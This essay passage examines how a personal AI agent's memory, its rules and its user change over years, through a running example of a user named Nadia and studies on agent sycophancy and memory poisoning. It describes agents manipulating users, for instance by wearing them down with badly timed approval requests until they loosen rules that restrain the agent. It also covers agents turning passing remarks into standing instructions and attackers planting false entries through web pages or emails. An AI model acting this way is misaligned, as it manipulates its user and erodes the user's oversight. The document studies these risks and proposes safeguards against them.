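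In Bovens's terms, the agent would become the forum and Nadia the actor. But the proposal includes no procedure for her to defend herself or appeal, and it does not specify which norms the agent should apply. In a commercial product, the vendor would probably choose them. The vendor would then judge its customer through software, while she might still have no effective way to hold it to account.

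Disengagement could also do more harm with a long-lived agent than with an ordinary chatbot. If a chatbot disengages, its user can open another one. Nadia's agent holds years of notes and is partway through several tasks for her, so if it disengaged in the middle of a refund claim, she could lose money. A vendor that adopted the proposal should at least have the agent finish or hand over what it has started, and give Nadia a person she can appeal to.

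## How user, agent and norms change over the years

Suppose it is October 2031. Nadia and Omar are meeting for dinner again, and her agent books an oyster bar and pays a deposit of 180 euros without asking her. The monitor reports no breach. Sometime in the past five years, an entry reading "shellfish is fine for Omar" replaced M1, and N1 now requires the agent to ask only above 300 euros.

Both changes may be what Nadia wants. But several different histories could have produced the same two entries.

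### Four histories behind the same entry

| What happened | Behind "shellfish is fine for Omar" | Behind "ask only above 300 euros" |
|---|---|---|
| The user changed | Omar now checks menus himself, and Nadia told the agent to leave it to him. | Nadia earns more and wants fewer questions. |
| The stored knowledge went out of date | A doctor ruled out the allergy in 2029, and the agent corrected its notes. | Prices rose until the old limit caught her weekly groceries, so she moved it. |
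| The agent influenced the user | The agent kept calling the allergy mild, and Nadia came to believe it. | The agent asked for approval at bad moments until she gave in. |
| Someone planted false information | A web page contained the claim, and the summariser stored it as a fact. | An email contained the new limit, and the agent stored it as her instruction. |

If Nadia has changed, the agent should adapt to the change. If a fact is out of date, the agent should correct it and check whether any rule depended on it. If information was planted, the agent should remove it and everything derived from it, then roll back its effects. There is no agreed response if the agent itself changed Nadia's mind.

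M1 and N1 also differ in who has the authority to change them. N1 is Nadia's own rule, so she can change it just by telling the agent. M1 is a fact about Omar's body, and Nadia may be mistaken when she tells the agent that he has outgrown the allergy. The agent should accept her new payment limit but ask how she knows the allergy is gone.

A rule's effect can also change while its wording stays the same. With inflation at 3 per cent a year, something that cost 100 euros in 2026 costs about 116 in 2031. If Nadia had left N1 unchanged, it would now apply to purchases that it once did not cover.

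### How a passing remark becomes a standing instruction

Some entries misrepresent the user from the moment the agent writes them. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, used the Personal Agent Sycophancy Benchmark (PASB) to test how this happens. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user. Most earlier tests measured it in the next reply, whereas PASB measures whether it carries over into later chats.

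Each of the 1,600 tasks has two chats. In the first, the user makes a claim over five messages. The software then wipes the conversation and keeps only the notes the agent chose to write. In the second chat, the user asks three neutral questions. In one task, a user insists that throwing things away is never right and recommends a method called Sentimental Archiving. When the user later asks for a decluttering guide for a client, the agent tells the client to catalogue everything using that method.

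Mao and colleagues ran the tasks on sixteen models in two open-source agent systems, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. Agents relied on the claim in later answers in 68.1 per cent of runs where they had saved it and 35.6 per cent where they had not. This comparison alone doesn't prove that saving the claim caused the later reliance, because an agent that saves a claim has often already accepted it. The gap was 28.4 percentage points when comparing runs of the same task, and 25.3 points when comparing runs with the same model and agent system.

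The agents also changed the claims as they wrote them down. In 38.8 per cent of runs, the note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, for instance by turning an opinion into a background fact. In 25 per cent, the note left out that the claim came from the user. N1 could easily change in this way. If Nadia is in a hurry, she might say, "Just pay it, I trust you." She means one bill, but the agent may write that payments no longer need her approval.

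Newer models failed much less often. In Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8 per cent with GPT-5.5 to 15.2 per cent with GPT-6 Sol. But across the newest models from four developers, the failure rate was still 40.8 per cent when the agent had saved the claim and 16.8 per cent when it had not.

These rates depend on what counts as a failure. Many of the claims are opinions or values rather than falsehoods, and in half the tasks the standard for a good answer is the top comment on an online advice forum. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 on any of the three answers could make a run a failure. On a sample, its scores were within one point of the human label for 88 per cent of answers, but a one-point error can change whether a run counts as a failure.

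Mao and colleagues tried four remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. The table shows failure rates for three of them on questions in the same field as the claim.

| What happened after the first chat | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user took the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asked the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
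| An instruction told the agent to treat every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

The fourth remedy was a strong instruction, given before the first chat, not to save the claim. Across all tasks, it lowered the failure rate from 35.3 to 29.3 per cent in Hermes-Agent and from 36.5 to 29.9 per cent in OpenClaw, about the same as in runs where the agent had saved nothing.

After two rounds of requests to correct or delete the note, about three quarters of the saved claims remained, even though the answers had improved. Nadia therefore can't infer from better answers that a note is gone. Treating every note as unverified worked best, but it would make the agent doubt M1 too. Mao and colleagues leave open how much useful personalisation would survive.

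Reorganising the stored memories helps less with this problem. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with memories grouped by subject. The best arrangement reduced the use of memories in unrelated subjects by about 9 percentage points. But when a memory contained a belief of the user's, the models wrongly deferred to it in about 95 per cent of cases, compared with 96.5 per cent for a plain list. Controlling what the agent stores looks more promising.

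### Telling a changed mind from a planted note

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) tries to separate genuine changes of preference from planted ones. In its example, an agent has recorded that a user likes detailed technical explanations. In week six, the agent receives a sentence stating that the user now wants short summaries without code. The same sentence could appear because the user has become a manager, wants brevity only in certain meetings, or is joking after a long answer, or because an attacker put it in a document that the agent read.

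Simple rules for deciding what to believe use the age of the old entry and the channel through which the new one arrived. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on any rule that uses only these two features:

share of planted updates accepted + share of genuine updates rejected ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ measures how different genuine and planted updates look on the two features when the attacker imitates genuine ones as closely as possible. If δ is 0, the updates look identical and the two error rates add up to at least 100 per cent, which is no better than tossing a coin. If δ is 0.7, the error rates add up to at least 30 per cent. An agent can get below this limit by asking the user, because her answer adds information.

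The CAPTURE system also uses the history of the interaction. For each new claim, it can keep the old entry, add the new one, restrict the old one to certain situations, revise it, ask the user, or quarantine the claim so that it can't affect any reply until something confirms it. Restricting an entry is useful when both versions are true, as when Nadia wants no questions about groceries but still wants them about concert tickets.

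Hossain and colleagues tested it on 480 invented histories of 96 users.

| Method | Planted information affected the reply | Genuine changes followed | Jokes, typos and weak hints stored as changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour recent entries | 51.6% | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Accept changes only through the user's own channel | 20.0% | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| A simpler model with the same training labels | 15.9% | 82.1% | 12.4% |
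| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% |

The simpler model performed almost as well as CAPTURE, so much of the improvement comes from training on labelled examples. The rate in the first column rose to 24.7 per cent against an attacker who had CAPTURE's released weights and adapted to them. The rule based on the user's channel then had a rate of 22.1 per cent, and the difference could be due to chance. The channel rule also has a weakness, because a user may paste somebody else's text into the chat. Planted text pasted in this way succeeded in 43.6 per cent of cases against the channel rule and in 17.5 per cent against CAPTURE.

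Each invented history has only 12 to 20 turns, and CAPTURE's settings would be a poor fit for five years. Confidence in an entry shrinks with time unless something confirms it. For the most stable type of entry, it is at most

starting confidence × e^(−0.01 × days since last confirmed)

That leaves 2.6 per cent of the starting confidence after a year without confirmation, and almost nothing after five years. The agent would lose confidence in M1 only because nobody had mentioned Omar's allergy. A long-lived agent needs different decay rates for different facts, because an allergy can last for life, while a friend's work schedule may be wrong within months.

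### Norms that the agent helped to shape

CAPTURE tries to determine whether an update really comes from the user. If the agent's badly timed requests wore Nadia down and she raised the limit herself, CAPTURE would be right to accept the update, because it did come from her. The monitor would then check payments against the new limit and find no breaches. That result would show that the agent followed her rule, but no longer that it served her, because its own requests had helped push her to change the rule.

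There is some evidence that using AI changes what people want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) followed about 980 people through a month of daily AI use. The share who preferred to share personal matters with AI rather than a human rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent overall. It rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent among people assigned personal conversations and from 24.9 to 34.4 per cent among those assigned open-ended ones, but barely changed among those assigned non-personal topics. This preference is about AI itself, so the result doesn't show that an agent can change somebody's rules about money.

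People also adapt how they communicate with an agent. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) reports that people who used a companion agent for 14 days shortened their opening accounts by 3.37 per cent each day, or roughly a third by the end, while rating the agent's help slightly higher. If the agent recorded the shorter messages as a new preference for brevity, it would wrongly treat a response to the agent as a trait of the user. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues more generally that a repeated choice may reflect earlier exposure, an existing preference, or both, and that harm can result even when the user and the system both pursue apparently reasonable goals.

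More than payment limits could be at stake. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) expect that people may consult assistants when choosing life goals, and that this will influence who they want to become.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives a mathematical account of the problem. Standard models of a learning agent assume one fixed reward function, a rule that scores each action by how good it is for the user. In this paper's model, the reward function depends on the user's state of mind, θ, which can change over time and in response to the agent. The agent influences the user if θ develops differently than it would with an agent that did nothing.

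Suppose Nadia is careful about money at first. She rates a month in which the agent asks her about payments at 5 and a month without such questions at 0. The agent can leave her as she is, or it can spend the first month wearing her down and ask nothing after that. If it wears her down, she becomes relaxed about money from the second month and then rates a month without questions at 8. The totals over a year depend on whether the careful or the relaxed Nadia's ratings count.

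| Whose ratings count | Leave her alone | Wear her down | Better-scoring choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia's, month by month | 12 × 5 = 60 | 0 + 11 × 8 = 88 | Wear her down |
| Nadia's at the start | 12 × 5 = 60 | 12 × 0 = 0 | Leave her alone |
| Nadia's at the end | 12 × 5 = 60 | 12 × 8 = 96 | Wear her down |

Nadia is more satisfied after the change, and no row contains a factual error about her. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that maximise engagement resemble the first row, and the usual way of training language models on human ratings can resemble the last. Neither the developer nor the vendor has to intend manipulation.

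Planning over a shorter period can remove the incentive. In this example, wearing her down scores 8 over two months and leaving her alone scores 10, but over three months the scores are 16 and 15. Carroll and colleagues show that shortening the period doesn't work in general. Clickbait, for example, attracts readers immediately and damages their trust in the website only later, so a system that plans over a short period favours it.

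### Present norms, earlier norms, reflection or less influence

Deferring to Nadia's present norms respects her as the person who has to live with the result. It also spares her from justifying a change of mind to software. But it rewards an agent for changing her norms into ones that are easier to satisfy.

A user's earlier norms look safer to follow because they predate the agent's influence. Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who has asked her assistant to help her eat healthily and refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. When she then orders fast food, the assistant has to choose between her two instructions. The objection to siding with the earlier one is lock-in, since people learn, recover and have children, and an agent that enforced their old wishes would hold them back. Following the earlier norms also doesn't remove all of the agent's influence. In another of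 their examples, Derek wants above all to be a poet. An assistant that serves this original ambition encourages him to become one, and keeps encouraging him even after he turns out to hate the life.

Another answer is to follow the norms that a person would endorse on reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) includes this among several constraints on an agent. It requires that the user's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged from her state of mind at the end, stay below a set level. The agent may have shaped that state of mind. A thoroughly worn-down Nadia would look back without regret, so reflection protects her only alongside another constraint, such as the paper's limit on manipulation. The paper sketches a theory, with no experiment and no settled way to measure regret or manipulation.

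Limiting the agent's influence avoids having to choose among Nadia's past, present and future selves. The agent could, for example, act only in ways that leave her preferences developing as they would have without it. But nobody can observe how Nadia would have spent the past five years without her agent. A strict limit would also rule out good influence, such as a budgeting lesson she asked for. Carroll and colleagues consider a more permissive rule, which allows influence if every version of the user would rate the result at least as highly as having an inactive agent. In many of their examples, the agent can satisfy this rule only by doing nothing. Kanwal and Tran make the same criticism and argue that influence is unavoidable and often harmless, so designers should govern it.

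Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, each of which either permitted undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. They remain fairly optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

For a personal agent, a narrower restriction may work. The agent could be allowed to suggest restaurants and savings plans but never to suggest loosening a rule that restrains it. A monitor could check much of this from the log, without knowing how Nadia would otherwise have changed. The agent should also keep each old version of a rule, with its date and who first proposed the change. If the log shows forty approval requests after midnight in the month before she raised the limit, she can see what may have influenced her. These measures would miss subtler influence, such as years of describing every purchase as a bargain.

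Alice's case differs from N1 because she was trying to bind her future self. N1 binds only the agent, and Nadia can approve any payment she likes. For promises like Alice's, the agent could ask the user in advance how they should be able to withdraw them, perhaps after a day's delay.

### Decisions by a model that no longer exists

In 2031, Omar discovers that an insurer knows about his allergy, and he asks Nadia why her agent told a restaurant about it in 2026. By then the vendor may have replaced every module of the agent and withdrawn the original language model.

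Replay tests can't show him why the old model wrote to the restaurant. If the new model also sends the message when given the old text, that shows only how the new model behaves. Asking the new model for the reason is no better. Mayne and colleagues found that models explain their own answers better than other models do, and here the new model would be explaining another model's action. It may still reply in the first person, as if it remembered sending the message.

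The explanation therefore has to rest on records that the software made in 2026. The most useful are:

- the text in the context window when the agent decided, or pointers to entries that still exist;
- the restaurants, messages and questions that the agent considered and rejected;
- the wording of N2 on that date, with any exceptions then in force;
- the versions of the model and the other modules;
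- the results of any counterfactual tests that somebody ran while the model was available.

Without such test results, the records can show that M1 was in the window but not whether it affected the decision, so the cause of many decisions will be unknown in 2031. A vendor could run these tests on the most important decisions, such as large payments and disclosures about health, before withdrawing a model. If the agent used an open-weight model, somebody could instead keep a copy and run the tests later, though they would also need the old software around it.

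Ding and colleagues argue that the effects of an agent's actions must remain traceable to the stored records that authorised them. They also list properties that a memory should preserve as it changes. For example, an entry should keep its provenance and not spread beyond its original scope. These are sensible tests for a move to a new version. If M1 was limited to meals with Omar, it must still have that limit after the move.

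The store, the rules and, if it survives, the company continue from 2026 to 2031. The company should remain answerable for the old decision even if no part of the old agent is still running.

### Asking about old norms again

Nadia may have forgotten N1 by 2031, and her agent can't tell from her silence whether she still wants it. The agent could ask her to confirm her rules from time to time. If she had 50 rules and reviewed each one once a year, she would get about one question a week. It would be better to ask when she starts a new job, when the agent gets a new tool that gives it more power, or when a rule has begun to stop something she always approves, because a rule's age is a poor reason to ask on its own.

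If Nadia doesn't reply, restrictions should stay in force and permissions should lapse, since a mistaken permission is the riskier of the two.

The wording of the agent's question can change the user's answer. Kanwal and Tran cite classic experiments in which people judged a medical treatment more favourably when the same odds were given as survival rates rather than mortality rates. "Do you still want control over larger payments?" and "Shall I stop interrupting you?" are both about rule N1, but the first encourages the user to keep it and the second to drop it. The agent should show her original sentence and its date, say what the rule did in the past year, and offer to keep, change or drop it. The agent gains freedom if she drops the rule, so fixed wording that the language model did not generate would be safer.

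### If the user can no longer decide

Suppose Nadia develops dementia in old age. She forgets that she has approved a payment and approves it again, or tells the agent to send money to a stranger. In the log, this behaviour could look like new generosity, fraud or a loss of capacity.

The agent shouldn't make the diagnosis. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult has capacity unless shown otherwise, and capacity is assessed for a particular decision at a particular time. Nadia might be able to choose a restaurant but not to sell her flat. An unwise decision doesn't prove a lack of capacity. The agent could delay unusual payments and repeat back what she has asked for, which would help in all three cases.

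It also can't simply alert her sister. N2 covers anyone's health information, including Nadia's own, so the agent would need an exception that she had approved while she was well. She could use it to name the people the agent may tell and those whose confirmation it needs before anyone else takes over. Similarly, in law, a person must make a lasting power of attorney while they still have capacity. An ordinary power of attorney ends when the person loses capacity, which may be when they need it most.

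Once Nadia loses capacity, she can also no longer hold the agent to account, and she was the person best placed to do so. A relative who controls the agent may misuse it. A second person who can read the log but cannot give the agent orders would reduce that risk. Her old rules still matter as evidence of what she wanted, but a helper must be able to change any rule that now harms her.

### When the user dies

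An agent can keep working after its user dies. Under N1, it would keep paying every bill below 100 euros but wait forever for approval of a 150-euro payment. It might also keep answering messages, so friends might not realise that Nadia was dead.

According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a human agent's authority ends when the agent learns that the principal has died. That seems a good default for software too. On learning of the death, the software should stop making new commitments and give a list of open ones to whoever settles the estate. An email reporting the death shouldn't be enough to make it stop, since anyone could fake one. Nor can it wait for the account to become inactive, as some online services do, because its own activity may keep the account active. Only Nadia's own actions should count as evidence that she is alive.

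Nadia's executor needs to know about the subscriptions and refunds in her memory store, but not about every dinner and quarrel. The GDPR doesn't protect data about the dead, although member states can add their own rules. It still protects data about the living, such as M1, which concerns Omar. Nadia should therefore be able to decide in advance what the agent deletes, what it passes on and to whom. By default, the agent should delete notes about other people.

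### How long the studies run

Research on how people and agents change together covers much shorter periods. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied people who sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. The study in *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents* (2025) also lasted five days, and many participants dropped out early. Hossain and colleagues collected conversations from 40 people over two to three weeks, and the study of emotional support lasted 28 days.

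The longest of these live studies, *MemUse* (2026), followed users of a system with memory for four months, with an average of 46.8 sessions each. Four months is about half a per cent of 60 years of adult life, and one fifteenth of the time between Nadia's two dinners. Users stayed active throughout, but the study had a target of 2,000 words a month, so their activity is weak evidence of how long people would use such a system by choice.

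Some test data cover longer periods. Hossain and colleagues also used simulated histories of about six months, and *MobileMem* (2026) tests memory systems on a year of mobile activity. In *VisionClaw* (2026), a study of an agent in smart glasses, one participant imported years of old logs and could ask what had happened on the same day five years earlier. Researchers can use such data to test whether an agent handles old facts correctly, but not to find out how it would have changed the person over those years, because the agent wasn't in use then.
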